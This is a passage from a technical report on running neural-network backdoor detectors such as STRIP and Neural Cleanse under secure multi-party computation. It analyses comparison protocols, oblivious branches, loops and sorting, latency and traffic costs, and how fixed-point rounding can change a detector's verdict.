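- g is 1 if r′ has a 1 there and z′ has a 0, so that r′ is larger at this position.
- e is 1 if the two numbers have the same bit there.

Because z′ is public, each server can compute its shares of g and e locally. The servers then merge neighbouring positions. If the higher position has the pair (g₁, e₁) and the lower one has (g₂, e₂), the pair for both together is

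g = g₁ ⊕ e₁·g₂
e = e₁·e₂

The lower position decides the result only if the two numbers tie at the higher one. Merging two groups of positions works the same way. Each merge takes two multiplications of shared bits, which the servers can do with Beaver triples modulo 2. They can do all merges at the same level of the tree in one round.

For 97 and 100, the servers' hidden values develop like this:

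| Stage | Pairs (g, e), from the highest bits to the lowest |
|---|---|
| Before merging | (0,1) (0,1) (0,1) (0,1) (1,0) (0,1) (0,0) |
| After round 1 | (0,1) (0,1) (1,0) (0,0) |
| After round 2 | (0,1) (1,0) |
| After round 3 | (1,0) |

The final g is 1, so there is a borrow. For these seven bits, the tree takes three rounds, while subtracting bit by bit from the right would take six. For 63 bits, the tree takes six rounds instead of 62. It needs about twice as many multiplications, but a server sends only two bits in each one, compared with 128 for a multiplication of 64-bit numbers.

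For ℓ-bit numbers, Damgård and colleagues count log₂(ℓ − 1) + 2 rounds, with the logarithm rounded up, and 6ℓ − 8 bits per party for the whole sign test. For 64-bit numbers, that is eight rounds and 376 bits (47 bytes) per party. The servers use one round to open z, six for the tree and one to convert the result.

The servers can reduce these figures if they know that x is small. If x fits into 16 bits, each server can take its share modulo 2¹⁶ and run the test on the shorter numbers, which takes six rounds and 88 bits. But if x is too large for 16 bits, the test may return the wrong sign without warning.

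Equality tests, which activation clustering needs to group examples by label, take less work. The servers open z = x + r. Since x is zero exactly when z and r agree in every bit, they only need to multiply the e values together. Labels for ten classes fit into four bits, so multiplying in a tree takes two rounds.

### Turning the answer back into a number

The sign test returns a bit shared modulo 2. If this bit is the final verdict, the servers can open it. But a detector often has to keep calculating with the bit, for example to count how many of 1,000 images the model labels "healthy", or to multiply an activation by its sign bit to compute a ReLU. Shares modulo 2 don't work for this because the bit 0 might have the shares 1 and 1, which cancel under XOR but add up to 2 as ordinary numbers.

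To convert a bit b, the servers use a random bit s that they prepared in both forms, modulo 2 and modulo 2^ℓ. They open c = b ⊕ s, which reveals nothing about b because s is random. Then they compute

b = c + s − 2·c·s

using the shares of s modulo 2^ℓ. Since c is public, this needs no further communication. If b = 1 and s = 1, they open c = 0 and get 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If b = 1 and s = 0, they open c = 1 and get 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The conversion takes one round, in which each server sends a single bit. A ReLU then needs one more multiplication, of the hidden number by the converted bit.

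Converting a shared number into shares of all its bits takes more work than a sign test, because the servers need the carry into every position, not just the top one. Detectors need all the bits to compute some non-linear functions. ABY, a two-party framework from 2015, can convert between additive shares, shared bits and the wire labels of garbled circuits, so a program can use whichever form suits each step.

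Whether switching to garbled circuits saves time depends on the network. Escudero and colleagues tested a biometric search, which computes the distance from a new record to every record on file and finds the smallest, as the assignment step of k-means does with cluster centers. With 1,000 records on a local network, their method took 0.12 seconds and HyCC, a compiler that builds on ABY, took 0.22. On a slow network, their method took 8.3 seconds because it needs more rounds, while HyCC's combination of additive shares and garbled circuits took 2.5. With 13,684 records on the slow network, the times were proportionally much closer, at 22.9 seconds for their method and 17.5 for HyCC.

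### Other ways to compare

Protocols with a fixed number of rounds existed long before these, but they needed many rounds. *Efficient Multi-Party Secure Comparison over Different Domains with Preprocessing Assistance* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 online rounds for a 2006 protocol by Damgård, Fitzi and three co-authors, and 15 for a 2007 protocol by Nishide and Ohta. Both take longer than the eight-round tree on any network.

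Nishide and Ohta work modulo a prime p and use the fact that a number q is below p/2 exactly when 2q mod p is even. With p = 11, doubling 3 gives 6, which is even, while doubling 7 gives 14, which leaves the odd remainder 3. Three such tests, on x, y and x − y, determine whether x is smaller than y. *Secure Order Based Voting Using Distributed Tallying* (2022) gives the total as 279ℓ + 5 multiplications, or 17,861 for 64-bit numbers, although the parties can move part of this into preprocessing.

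Catrina and de Hoogh reduced the number of rounds to three in 2010. Their protocol computes a sum over every position where the secret number has a 1 and the public number has a 0. Each such position adds 2^d, where d is the number of higher positions at which the two numbers differ. Only the highest position at which they differ can add 1, because d is 0 there, and every other contribution is even. The sum is therefore odd exactly when the secret number is larger, so the parties only have to find the sum's lowest bit. If the secret number is 100 and the public number is 97, the sum is 1.

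Each power of 2 in this sum is a product of factors that are either 1 or 2. Because no factor is zero, the parties can mask all the factors by multiplication and compute the products in a single round. A zero factor would stay zero under such a mask, which would reveal it. Malten and colleagues reduce the online traffic of this protocol to about a third by handling several bits at a time. They also improve tree-based protocols, which they say are the most common in practice.

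Some of these protocols only work if the modulus leaves spare bits above the largest input. *Rabbit* (Makri, Rotaru and colleagues, 2021) removed this requirement, and its tree-based protocol has since become the usual baseline for comparison protocols that support any number of parties.

If there are exactly two servers, they don't need the mask. In the example with shares of −3, the carry is 1 when the lower part of the first share is greater than 127 minus the lower part of the second. The first server knows one side of this inequality and the second server knows the other. Comparing the two sides without revealing them is Yao's "millionaires' problem" from 1982, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth.

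CrypTFlow2, a 2020 system for running neural networks between two parties, compares secret numbers using oblivious transfer. *TAMI-MPC* (2026) describes the steps for 32-bit numbers. The parties divide each number into eight blocks of four bits. For each block, one party prepares a masked answer for all 16 possible values of the other party's block, and the other party receives the answer for its actual value. A tree then merges the eight results. Without the blocks, the first party would have to prepare 2³² answers. Most of the computation and communication goes into preparing the random oblivious transfers.

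Comparison with function secret sharing takes only one online round. A dealer chooses r and gives each server a share of r and a key. The servers open z = x + r, and each applies its key to z to get a share of the answer. The two keys together encode the correct answer for every possible z, but neither key alone reveals r. The servers need a new pair of keys for each comparison.

*Efficient 2PC for Constant Round Secure Equality Testing and Comparison* (Lu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-round protocol for two semi-honest parties. The table shows what one comparison of 64-bit numbers requires in each approach. Except in the first row, the figures follow from the paper's formulas for two parties who each know one of the numbers.

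| Approach | Online rounds | Online traffic, both parties (bytes) | Preprocessing traffic (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask and tree | 8 | 94 | about 4,800 |
| CrypTFlow2 | 10 | 1,136 | none listed |
| ABY | 11 | 2,208 | 6,424 |
| Garbled circuit | 2 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Function secret sharing | 1 | 16 | 4,152, from a dealer |
| Lu and colleagues | 3 | 112 | about 14,600 |

The preprocessing figure in the first row comes from measurements by Escudero and colleagues with semi-honest security.

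Which protocol is faster depends on whether preprocessing is counted. On a very fast local network, Lu and colleagues' protocol made 10,000 comparisons of 64-bit numbers in 13 milliseconds online, after 21 seconds of preprocessing. A garbled circuit took 122 milliseconds in total for the same work. The faster online phase might help a detector that screens patients' scans all day, if the servers can do the preprocessing overnight, but it doesn't help one that runs once on a finished model.

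Function secret sharing depends even more on its preprocessing. Lu and colleagues had two parties generate the keys without a dealer, which took 46 seconds for 1,000 comparisons of 16-bit numbers. They report no time for 32-bit numbers, because the work grows exponentially with the number of bits. Hospitals that want to use function secret sharing therefore need a third institution to act as dealer, and it must not collude with either server.

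### The price of distrust

The number of servers and the kind of cheating they guard against matter more than the choice of tree. Escudero and colleagues ran a million 63-bit comparisons in parallel on large cloud servers, including all preprocessing. The last two columns below scale their results to all million comparisons.

| Servers | Security | Comparisons per second | Traffic per comparison (kilobits) | Time for a million | Traffic for a million |
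|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, either may be corrupt | Malicious | 4,400 | 1,310.5 | 227 s | 164 GB |
| Two, either may be corrupt | Semi-honest | 275,600 | 39.0 | 3.6 s | 4.9 GB |
| Three, at most one corrupt | Malicious | 170,400 | 5.4 | 5.9 s | 0.7 GB |
| Three, at most one corrupt | Semi-honest | 1,607,600 | 0.4 | 0.6 s | 0.05 GB |

These figures already include the speedup from switching to bits. When the two malicious-secure servers did all the work modulo 2⁶⁴, they completed only about 500 comparisons per second.

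Protocols with malicious security run almost 40 times faster with three servers than with two. The hospitals would have to trust that no two of the three servers collude, so the speed of their detector depends heavily on whether they can find three independent institutions to run the servers. These measurements are from 2020, and faster ways of preparing oblivious transfers should considerably reduce the traffic between two servers. Escudero and colleagues expected such methods to reduce the traffic for their edaBits by a factor of 50 to 100, but had not implemented them.

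### Tests in parallel and tests in sequence

The times below apply the formula from the first section to a detector, assuming 64-bit numbers, a link of one gigabit per second, and a latency of either 0.2 milliseconds, as in a data centre, or 50 milliseconds, as between distant cities. They cover only the online phase and leave out local computation. Each cell lists the time for the short latency first, then the long one.

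| Approach | One test | A million tests in parallel | A thousand tests in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask and tree | 1.6 ms / 0.4 s | 0.38 s / 0.78 s | 1.6 s / 400 s |
| Garbled circuit | 0.4 ms / 0.1 s | 16.4 s / 16.5 s | 0.4 s / 100 s |
| Function secret sharing | 0.2 ms / 0.05 s | 0.06 s / 0.11 s | 0.2 s / 50 s |

Almost all of a single test's running time is network latency. With the mask-and-tree protocol and the long latency, the eight rounds take 400 milliseconds, while sending the 47 bytes takes less than a microsecond. A million independent tests share the same eight rounds, so together they take only about twice as long as one.

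A thousand comparisons in sequence, each needing the previous result, take 8,000 rounds. Over the long distance, they take more than 500 times as long as the million parallel ones, even though they send a thousandth of the data. Garbled circuits reduce the waiting but are slow for large batches, because each comparison requires sending two kilobytes.

The methods differ much more in when they send data than in how much they send. For a million comparisons, function secret sharing needs about 33 gigabits of keys. Including preprocessing, garbled circuits also need about 33 gigabits, and the mask-and-tree protocol between two semi-honest servers needs 39.

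Measured times can be far longer than the formula suggests. Wang, Chang and colleagues ran 10,000 comparisons of 64-bit numbers with semi-honest security over a simulated link with a 100-millisecond delay, 100 megabits per second of bandwidth and 1% packet loss. The Rabbit protocol took 25.7 seconds. By the formula, eight rounds with 47 bytes per comparison would take less than one second, so the formula is better treated as a lower limit.

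Wang, Chang and colleagues' own protocol took 13.1 seconds. It uses a dealer to prepare multiplications of up to eight bits at once, so a tree over 64 positions needs two levels instead of six. They also built a version for prime moduli with only two online rounds. With a 61-bit prime and the long delay, it was 16 to 19 times as fast as Rabbit for ten comparisons. On a local network, Rabbit was faster because the new version needs more local computation. The two-round version would therefore help with a single verdict at the end of a detector, but not with the ReLUs of a large model.

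Most of the comparisons in STRIP can run in parallel. Suppose the model has ten layers with 10,000 ReLUs each, and the detector uses ten blends. Checking one incoming scan then takes a million comparisons, plus one for the threshold. The ten blends can go through the model together, but each layer needs the previous layer's output, so the million comparisons form ten batches of 100,000. With the mask-and-tree protocol, these batches take 80 rounds and about 0.4 seconds at the short latency, or 4.4 seconds at the long one. Running the blends one after another would take 800 rounds, or 40 seconds of waiting at the long latency between distant cities.

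K-means also parallelises well. In each iteration, the servers can check all the scans at once to see which centre each is nearer to, so the comparisons in 20 iterations take 160 rounds however many scans there are.

Neural Cleanse is much slower. Its search can process all the labels at the same time, but each step starts from the trigger the previous step produced. With 1,000 steps on the same ten-layer model, the ReLUs alone need 80,000 rounds, which adds 16 seconds of waiting at the short latency and 67 minutes at the long one. The backward passes add no comparisons, because the derivative of a ReLU is the sign bit that the servers have already computed.

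In this case, traffic is an even bigger problem than latency. If each step uses 32 images for each of ten labels, the whole search makes 32 billion comparisons. Each comparison requires 376 bits of online messages, and sending them all takes 3.3 hours. Function secret sharing would cut the total time spent waiting for messages to travel between distant cities to about eight minutes, but the dealer would have to supply 133 terabytes of keys.

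## What happens to branches, loops and sorting when the data are secret?

A comparison protocol outputs its result as secret shares, so the servers cannot use it to decide what to do next. Ordinary programs make such decisions constantly. Neural Cleanse raises or lowers the weight λ depending on how many images the trigger causes the model to misclassify, k-means stops when the assignments stop changing, and a sorting program swaps two numbers only if they are in the wrong order.

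If the servers followed these rules as written, their path through the program would reveal the data. The *ORQ* paper (Baum and Buxbaum, 2025), which describes a system for running database queries under MPC, gives the example of a program that copies a into c if a is greater than b, and otherwise copies b into d. A server that sees whether c or d changes learns whether a is greater than b, even though it has only shares of both numbers. The running time and the number of messages can reveal the same thing. A program under MPC therefore has to be oblivious, meaning it performs the same operations and memory accesses for all inputs of the same size.

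### Branches and filters

To make an if-statement oblivious, the servers compute both outcomes and combine them. If b is the secret result of the test, x the outcome for "true" and y the outcome for "false", the combined value is

b·x + (1 − b)·y

The servers can also write this as y + b·(x − y), which takes only one secure multiplication. Suppose Neural Cleanse doubles λ when the trigger works on more than 99% of the images and halves it otherwise. With λ = 8, the servers compute both x = 16 and y = 4. If b is 1, the formula gives 4 + 1·12 = 16, and if b is 0, it gives 4. Opening b at each step would save some work, but over 1,000 steps for each of ten labels, the servers would collect 10,000 bits about how the model responds to triggers.

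Computing both sides of a branch wastes a lot of time if one side is slow and rarely needed. A program that takes one unit of time in 99% of cases and 100 units in the rest averages about two units, but its oblivious version always takes 101 because it runs both sides.

Some branches exist only to prevent an error. A k-means program, for example, skips the division by the cluster size if the cluster is empty. Under MPC, the servers divide anyway and get a meaningless number. This does no harm, because shared values are integers and multiplying any integer by b = 0 gives zero. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the result could be "not a number", which multiplying by zero doesn't change.

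Filters work in a similar way. An oblivious filter cannot delete anything, because the length of the remaining list would show how many items it rejected. Baum and Buxbaum keep every row of a table and add a secret bit that marks the row as valid or invalid. Suppose that four scans have outlier scores of 3, 9, 4 and 8, and that a detector rejects scores above 5. The secret bits are then 1, 0, 1 and 0. If the scans have an average brightness of 10, 70, 20 and 60, the mean over the accepted scans is

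(1·10 + 0·70 + 1·20 + 0·60) ÷ (1 + 0 + 1 + 0) = 15

The servers process all four scans and divide by a count they cannot see. If they then train a new model without the rejected scans, they still have to run every scan through it and multiply the rejected scans' gradients by 0, so the filter saves no time.

Spectral signatures avoid this problem because the defender fixes in advance how many examples to remove. Once the servers sort the examples by score, they can delete the last 375 positions for each label without learning anything new. Activation clustering removes a cluster whose size depends on the data, so the servers must either keep all the examples or reveal the cluster's size.

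The overhead of filtering under MPC grows when a program filters repeatedly. Jiang trains decision trees under MPC, where each internal node divides its examples between two branches. An ordinary program sends each example to only one node per level, so with six levels of internal nodes it processes every example six times. Under MPC, no server may learn which branch an example took, so each node receives all the examples, along with secret bits that mark its own. Six levels contain 63 nodes, so the servers process every example 63 times.

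### Loops

A loop that stops on a secret condition either runs to a fixed limit or reveals when it stopped. Suppose k-means settles after 4 iterations for the scans labelled "healthy" and after 9 for those labelled "pneumonia". If the hospitals set the limit at 20, the servers run 20 iterations for each label. The extra iterations change nothing, because k-means returns the same centres once the assignments have settled. If the limit is too low, the result may be wrong, and the servers can't detect this unless they compute a convergence check and reveal its result.

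Other loops would give a wrong result if they kept running after their stopping condition was met. The servers therefore keep a secret bit d that changes from 0 to 1 when the condition is met, and they replace each update u with (1 − d)·u. If a value goes from 0 to 5, 9 and 12 and should stop there, d becomes 1 after the third step, and the servers add 0 in every later step. They still have to compute u in each of those steps.

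If the servers opened d after every step, they could stop on time. With a limit of 1,000 steps, however, the stopping point has 1,000 possible values and can reveal up to ten bits of information. If the servers open d only every 100 steps, the stopping point reveals at most about 3.3 bits, and they waste at most 99 steps.

The stopping point can also show up in the running time. In the MPC experiments in *SecP-Tuning* (2025), training ended once accuracy had not improved for 1,000 steps. One method took 86 hours on film reviews with 47 tokens (words or parts of words) and 81 hours on news articles with 107 tokens. Longer texts take more time per step, so training on the news articles must have stopped after fewer steps. Anyone who knows the time per step could calculate the number of steps from the total time.

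### Secret positions

Looking up an entry in a list also reveals data, because fetching entry 3 shows the server that the index was 3. The simplest remedy is to read the whole list. Suppose the list is 20, 35, 50, 65 and the secret index is 3. The servers test the index for equality with 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives the secret bits 0, 0, 1 and 0. They multiply each entry by its bit and add the results to get 0·20 + 0·35 + 1·50 + 0·65 = 50.

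Writing to a secret position works the same way. To update the centres in k-means, the servers multiply each scan by 1 for its own cluster and by 0 for the other, then add the results to the two clusters' totals. All the tests and multiplications can run in parallel, so a longer list needs more traffic but hardly any more rounds.

For very long lists, oblivious RAM avoids the full scan. Oded Goldreich and Rafail Ostrovsky developed this technique in the 1980s and 1990s. It stores the entries in random places. Each access reads only a small part of the memory and then moves the entry to a new random place, so that two accesses to the same entry look unrelated. Under MPC, no server may know where an entry is, so the servers also have to run a protocol to keep track of the locations. A scan is faster for short lists, and the lists in the four detectors that require secret positions are mostly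 very short, such as two clusters or ten labels.

A classifier turns its scores into a label by finding the position of the largest score, an operation called argmax. The servers can do this as a knockout tournament. For the scores 3, 9, 4 and 7, they compare 3 with 4 and 9 with 7 in parallel, use the formula for branches to keep 4 and 9, then compare those. Comparing the winner with all the original scores gives the secret bits 0, 1, 0 and 0, which the servers can use directly for a lookup.

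With function secret sharing, Jiang's version of this tree takes 2·log₂ n + 1 rounds for n scores, or 21 rounds for 1,024 scores. Jiang also discusses comparing every score with every other at once, which takes only two rounds. But for 1,024 scores, that requires more than a million comparisons, while the tree requires about 2,000 evaluations of the comparison function. For ten classes, comparing all pairs is practical and saves time on a slow network.

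### Sorting

Standard sorting algorithms choose their next comparison based on the results of earlier ones. A sorting network instead fixes all the comparisons in advance. Each one is a comparator, which takes the numbers in two slots and puts the smaller one in a designated slot. If b is 1 when x is smaller than y, the two outputs are

smaller = y + b·(x − y)
larger = x − b·(x − y)

Both use the same product, so a comparator takes one comparison and one multiplication.

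The bitonic network, a common design, sorts four numbers in three layers of two comparators each. The first layer puts slots 1 and 2 in ascending order and slots 3 and 4 in descending order. The second compares slot 1 with 3 and slot 2 with 4, and the third compares slot 1 with 2 and slot 3 with 4. Both of these layers put the smaller number in the lower-numbered slot.

| Stage | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
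|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95 | 12 | 80 | 90 |
| After layer 1 | 12 | 95 | 90 | 80 |
| After layer 2 | 12 | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| After layer 3 | 12 | 80 | 90 | 95 |

The numbers are already in order after the second layer, but the servers cannot see this and run the third layer anyway.

For n = 2ᵏ numbers, the bitonic network has k(k + 1)/2 layers with n/2 comparators each, which makes it efficient for short lists but not for long ones. For spectral signatures, the servers might have to rank 5,000 examples per label. They would pad the list to 8,192 entries and use 91 layers, or 372,736 comparators in total. Quicksort, a standard algorithm that repeatedly divides a list into smaller and larger numbers, needs about 71,000 comparisons on average to sort the 5,000 examples.

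The servers can use quicksort if they first shuffle the list into a random order that no server knows. They then reveal the result of each comparison, which shows how the shuffled items compare but not where they were before. All the values must be different, since ties would show up in the results. The servers can ensure this by attaching each item's original position to its value as a tie-breaker.

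In Baum and Buxbaum's two-server protocol, each server chooses a permutation and the servers apply both in turn. To apply its permutation π, the first server reorders its own share of the list, but it must also reorder the second server's share, x, without seeing it. During preprocessing, the first server receives π and a list B₀, while the second receives a random list A and a list B₁, chosen so that π(A) = B₀ + B₁. The second server sends x − A. The first server applies π to this and adds B₀, which gives π(x) − B₁. Together with the second server's B₁, this forms a sharing of π(x), and neither server learns anything about the other's secret. The servers then swap roles for the other permutation.

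*Bucket Oblivious Sort* (2020) also combines a secret shuffle with an ordinary sort, for data in untrusted storage. It estimates that this method, which has a very small chance of failure, is at least five times as fast as a bitonic network for about a billion items.

Radix sort needs no comparisons. It sorts by the lowest bit, then the next, and so on, without changing the order of items that have the same bit. For example, the numbers 6, 3, 5 and 2 end in the bits 0, 1, 1 and 0. The two numbers ending in 0 go to positions 1 and 2, and the others go to positions 3 and 4, which gives 6, 2, 3, 5. To find an item's new position, the servers count the zeros and ones before it. Counting requires only additions, and one multiplication per item selects the right count. The servers then shuffle the items together with their new positions, reveal the positions and move the items. *Secure Sparse Matrix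 Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) calls oblivious radix sort the state of the art when most of the servers are honest. Shuffling is less efficient without an honest majority.

Radix sort works especially well for short values. If the labels have four bits, the servers need only four passes to group the training examples by label for activation clustering. Examples with the same label are then next to each other, but the boundaries between the groups remain secret. If the hospitals reveal the size of each class, the servers can process each group separately. Otherwise, they must run the clustering for each label on all the examples, with those that have other labels multiplied by zero, which takes about ten times as much work.

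Sorting also gives the median, because the middle position is public even when the values are secret. Similarly, a hospital that wants STRIP to reject 1% of clean inputs can sort the entropies of 2,000 clean inputs and use the 20th smallest as the threshold.

### The outlier test in Neural Cleanse

Suppose the hospitals run Neural Cleanse on a secret-shared model with ten classes. The trigger search returns ten secret mask sizes, and the servers have to test whether any is suspiciously small. They pad the list to 16 slots with six very large numbers, which sorting moves to the last six slots. The median of the ten sizes is then the average of the numbers in slots 5 and 6.

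The usual test includes several divisions, which are slow on shared numbers, but the servers can rearrange it to avoid them. Let M be the sum of the two middle sizes, so that the median is M/2. For each size s, the servers compute

D = |2s − M|

which is twice its distance from the median. They sort these ten values and add the two middle ones to get S, which is four times the median absolute deviation. A label's anomaly index is above 2 exactly when

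10,000·D > 14,826·S

For example, let the ten sizes be 12, 80, 85, 90, 92, 96, 100, 105, 110 and 120. The two middle sizes add up to M = 188. The size 12 has D = 164, and the next largest D is 52. In sorted order, the two middle values of D are 18 and 22, so S = 40. The right-hand side is 593,040. The left-hand side is 1,640,000 for the size 12 and at most 520,000 for the others, so the servers flag only the label with size 12.

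A bitonic network with 16 slots has 10 layers and 80 comparators. With the eight-round comparison from the previous section, each layer takes nine rounds, including one for the multiplication. One sort therefore takes 90 rounds, and the two sorts take 180. Computing the absolute values takes another nine rounds, as does the final test, which includes checking that a flagged mask is smaller than the median. The whole outlier test takes 198 rounds, or 0.04 seconds with a latency of 0.2 milliseconds and 9.9 seconds with a latency of 50 milliseconds. The traffic is negligible because there are only 180 comparisons.

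For such a short list, the servers can find the median faster without sorting. They compare all 45 pairs of sizes at once and count how many sizes are smaller than each one, which gives its rank. Then they test which sizes have the two middle ranks and select those. This takes 13 rounds instead of 90, so at the long latency, doing it twice takes 1.3 seconds instead of 9.

### The trigger search

The search takes much longer. Its running time is roughly the number of labels times the steps per label times the time for one secure forward and backward pass. With Pandey and Ye's 1,000 steps per label, ten labels take 10,000 passes.

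Jiang measured secure training passes on CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes. The experiments used four servers with a GPU each, semi-honest security, a fast local network and one image per pass. A pass took 0.35 seconds for AlexNet (eight layers) and 1.23 seconds for VGG16 (16 layers). At those speeds, 10,000 passes would take an estimated 58 minutes for AlexNet and 3.4 hours for VGG16. Without MPC, they would take 31 and 67 seconds.

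Jiang reports long-distance times only for inference. On a link with a 40-millisecond round trip and 100 megabits per second, AlexNet took 2.60 seconds instead of 0.12. If training slows down by the same factor, and the time increases in proportion to latency, a training pass takes about 9.5 seconds at 50 milliseconds. The table's long-latency column uses this rough conversion and is the most relevant one for hospitals in different cities. *Beyond Latency* (2026), which compares the costs of MPC and homomorphic encryption, treats a 70-millisecond round trip as the main case and a local network as an optimistic reference.

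| Part of Neural Cleanse | 0.2 ms latency | 50 ms latency |
|---|---|---|
| Both sorts, with bitonic networks | 0.036 s | 9 s |
| Rest of the outlier test | 0.004 s | 0.9 s |
| Trigger search, AlexNet (estimate) | 58 minutes | 26 hours |
| Trigger search, VGG16 (estimate) | 3.4 hours | 3.4 days |

For AlexNet, the search takes almost 90,000 times as long as the outlier test at the short latency and almost 10,000 times as long at the long one. So a faster sorting algorithm would make no noticeable difference.

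The estimates for the search could be too high or too low. A training pass computes gradients for the weights, which a trigger search does not need because it leaves the model unchanged. The servers can also search for all ten labels in parallel, which could reduce the waiting time at the long latency from 26 hours to less than three. But a search normally uses more than one image per step. With 32 images per step, and no gain from processing them together, the 58 minutes would become 31 hours.

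Bandwidth also affects running time. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026) describes training a model on medical data with three servers. Reducing the bandwidth from 5 gigabits per second to 1, with the same latency, increased the training time from about 1,200 seconds to 2,700. Jiang's local network ran at 10 gigabits per second, so the search would probably take longer on an ordinary connection.

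Other systems have running times of a similar order of magnitude for small models. *NOMAI* (Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) divides training among committees of users' devices and replaces the comparisons in activation functions with polynomials. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, each device computes for 0.283 seconds per training step, or 47 minutes for 10,000 steps.

Homomorphic encryption avoids the waiting between rounds. Mihara trained another digit classifier entirely on encrypted data in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (2026). On a GPU, 1,000 updates took 2,967 seconds, so 10,000 would take about 8.2 hours, regardless of the distance between the parties. For a small model, this could be faster than MPC between distant cities. But the outlier test would be harder to run this way because it consists mostly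 of comparisons.

The search is far slower for language models. *SecP-Tuning* measures prompt tuning, which is very similar to searching for a trigger because it keeps the model's weights fixed and optimises a short sequence of vectors in front of the text. On a local network, one step for the 24-layer RoBERTa-large took 882 seconds and generated 1,116 gigabytes of traffic. At that speed, 1,000 steps for a single label would take ten days and generate more than a petabyte of traffic.

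The backward pass took 605 of the 882 seconds and the forward pass took 273. The backward pass is slow because the functions in a language model have more complicated derivatives than a ReLU. The optimiser took only 3.6 seconds because the prompt has far fewer values than the model.

*SecP-Tuning* itself avoids the backward pass. After each forward pass, the servers send the model's outputs to the data owner, who computes the loss in plaintext and uses it to choose the next prompt. This reduces a step to 174 seconds, or 55 with a faster form of attention, the operation that relates the words of a text to one another. A trigger search could work the same way, but the hospital running it would see the hidden model's outputs at every step. Gradient-free methods also work poorly with many variables, and an image trigger can have thousands.

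### Stopping the search early

In plaintext, Wang and colleagues cut the search time on their 1,283-label model by three quarters by stopping early for most labels. The short search for every label took 35 minutes, and the full search for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones took another 44. The backdoored label's anomaly index was almost the same, at 3.92 instead of 3.91, and false alarms fell from 23 to 9.

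The servers could save a similar share of the work under MPC without revealing which labels look suspicious. They would run the short search for a fixed number of steps, then sort the labels by mask size, moving each label's number and trigger along with its size. They would continue the search only for the first 100 slots, without knowing which labels these contain. A bitonic sorting network for 1,283 labels needs 2,048 slots and 66 layers. Sorting would take 594 rounds, or 30 seconds at the long latency, not counting the traffic for moving the triggers.

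This does not help with ten classes, because the outlier test calculates the median and the typical deviation from the mask sizes of the ordinary labels. The hospitals could instead use fewer steps for every label. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the short search took about a ninth as long as the full one, and the backdoored label's rank had nearly settled by then. If a ninth of the steps were also enough for the ten-class model, the AlexNet search would take about 6.5 minutes at the short latency and 2.9 hours at the long one. The hospitals would have to choose the number of steps in advance, using similar models that they can read, because the servers cannot detect whether the masks are still shrinking.

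## How do rounding and approximated functions change a detector's verdict?

A detector that runs on shares or ciphertexts computes different numbers than it would in plaintext, though usually by a tiny amount. Even a tiny error can change the verdict if a score is close enough to the threshold for the error to move it to the other side.

### Rounding after every multiplication

With two fractional bits, the servers multiply each value by four, so they store 1.25 as 5 and 1.75 as 7. The product of these integers, 35, has four fractional bits and stands for 35/16, or 2.1875. To get back to two fractional bits, the servers divide 35 by 4, which gives 8.75, and then round.

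Two servers can do this without communicating, using a method called local truncation. With arithmetic modulo 256, the first server divides its share by 4 and rounds down. The second subtracts its share from 256, divides by 4, rounds down and takes the negative of the result. The outcome depends on how the random shares happened to fall:

| Shares of 35 | New shares | Sum | Stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
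| 200 and 91 | 50 and −41 | 9 | 2.25 |
| 203 and 88 | 50 and −42 | 8 | 2.00 |
| 20 and 15 | 5 and −60 | −55 | −13.75 |

The first two results are the nearest numbers above and below the true value. The third is badly wrong because the method relies on the shares adding up to more than 256 and wrapping around, and 20 and 15 don't. For the number 35, the same error occurs with 36 of the 256 possible first shares.

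With 64-bit shares, the failure is much rarer. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use 16 fractional bits in *VeilTune*, a protocol for fine-tuning language models under MPC, and estimate the probability of failure at |x|·2⁻³¹ for a product x. For a product of 1, that is about one in two billion, but when a failure occurs, the result is off by about four billion. More fractional bits make failures more common. *Spin* (2024), an MPC framework for GPUs, calculates a probability of 2⁻¹¹, or about one in 2,000, for 26 fractional bits.

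Even rare truncation failures can occur in large computations. *High Performance Logistic Regression for Privacy-Preserving Genome Analysis* (2020) describes a training run with more than seven billion secure multiplications. If the servers truncated that many products of size 1 separately with 16 fractional bits, they could expect about three failures. A failure just before the activation function did little harm, because the function pushed the number back into its normal range, but a failure in a weight update replaced the weight with a random number, and training could not recover. The remedy was to use only 10 to 12 fractional bits.

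The trigger search in Neural Cleanse has the same weakness. It carries the mask, the pattern and Adam's running averages from one step to the next for 1,000 steps, so one huge gradient would distort many later steps. If a failure corrupts one of the final mask values, that label's mask size is off by about four billion. This hides a backdoor if the error is upwards, or makes a clean label look suspicious if it is downwards.

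Xie and colleagues let failures happen during training and cancel the affected updates. The servers test whether a step's gradient is implausibly large and use the result to cancel the update while keeping it secret, so neither server learns which steps they skipped. On four text tasks, accuracy stayed within 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points of plaintext training. A trigger search could use the same test.

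Exact truncation avoids the failures but adds communication to every multiplication. Three servers can't use the local method, so they need a protocol. The protocol in *The Communication-Friendly Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning against Malicious Adversaries* (2024) uses one round and 384 bits of communication in preprocessing for a 64-bit number, and none online. It can still round the wrong way or, rarely, fail.

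### Too few bits or too many

With 12 fractional bits, any number below 1/4096 becomes zero. This can make STRIP reject a clean image. Suppose that for every blend of a clean image, the model assigns 99.97% to one class and 0.01% to each of three others. The entropy is 0.0044. In the test with the large, semi-transparent trigger, clean images had an entropy of at least 0.0035 and triggered ones at most 0.0024, so this image should pass. But with 12 fractional bits, the three small probabilities become zero and the entropy drops to 0.0007, so STRIP would reject the image. With 16 bits, the entropy is 0.0041 and the image passes.

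Too many fractional bits leave too little room for large numbers. With 64-bit shares and 16 fractional bits, a product has 32 fractional bits before truncation and must stay below 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion. Multiplying 50,000 by 50,000 exceeds this limit, so the result wraps around to about −1.8 billion without warning.

Pang, Yuan and Wang (*MPCDIFF*, 2024) tested small neural networks in three MPC frameworks with 12 to 32 fractional bits. In the two frameworks that use powers of two, the networks handled difficult inputs best with 15 to 17 bits, and their accuracy on ordinary test data fell sharply above 18 bits.

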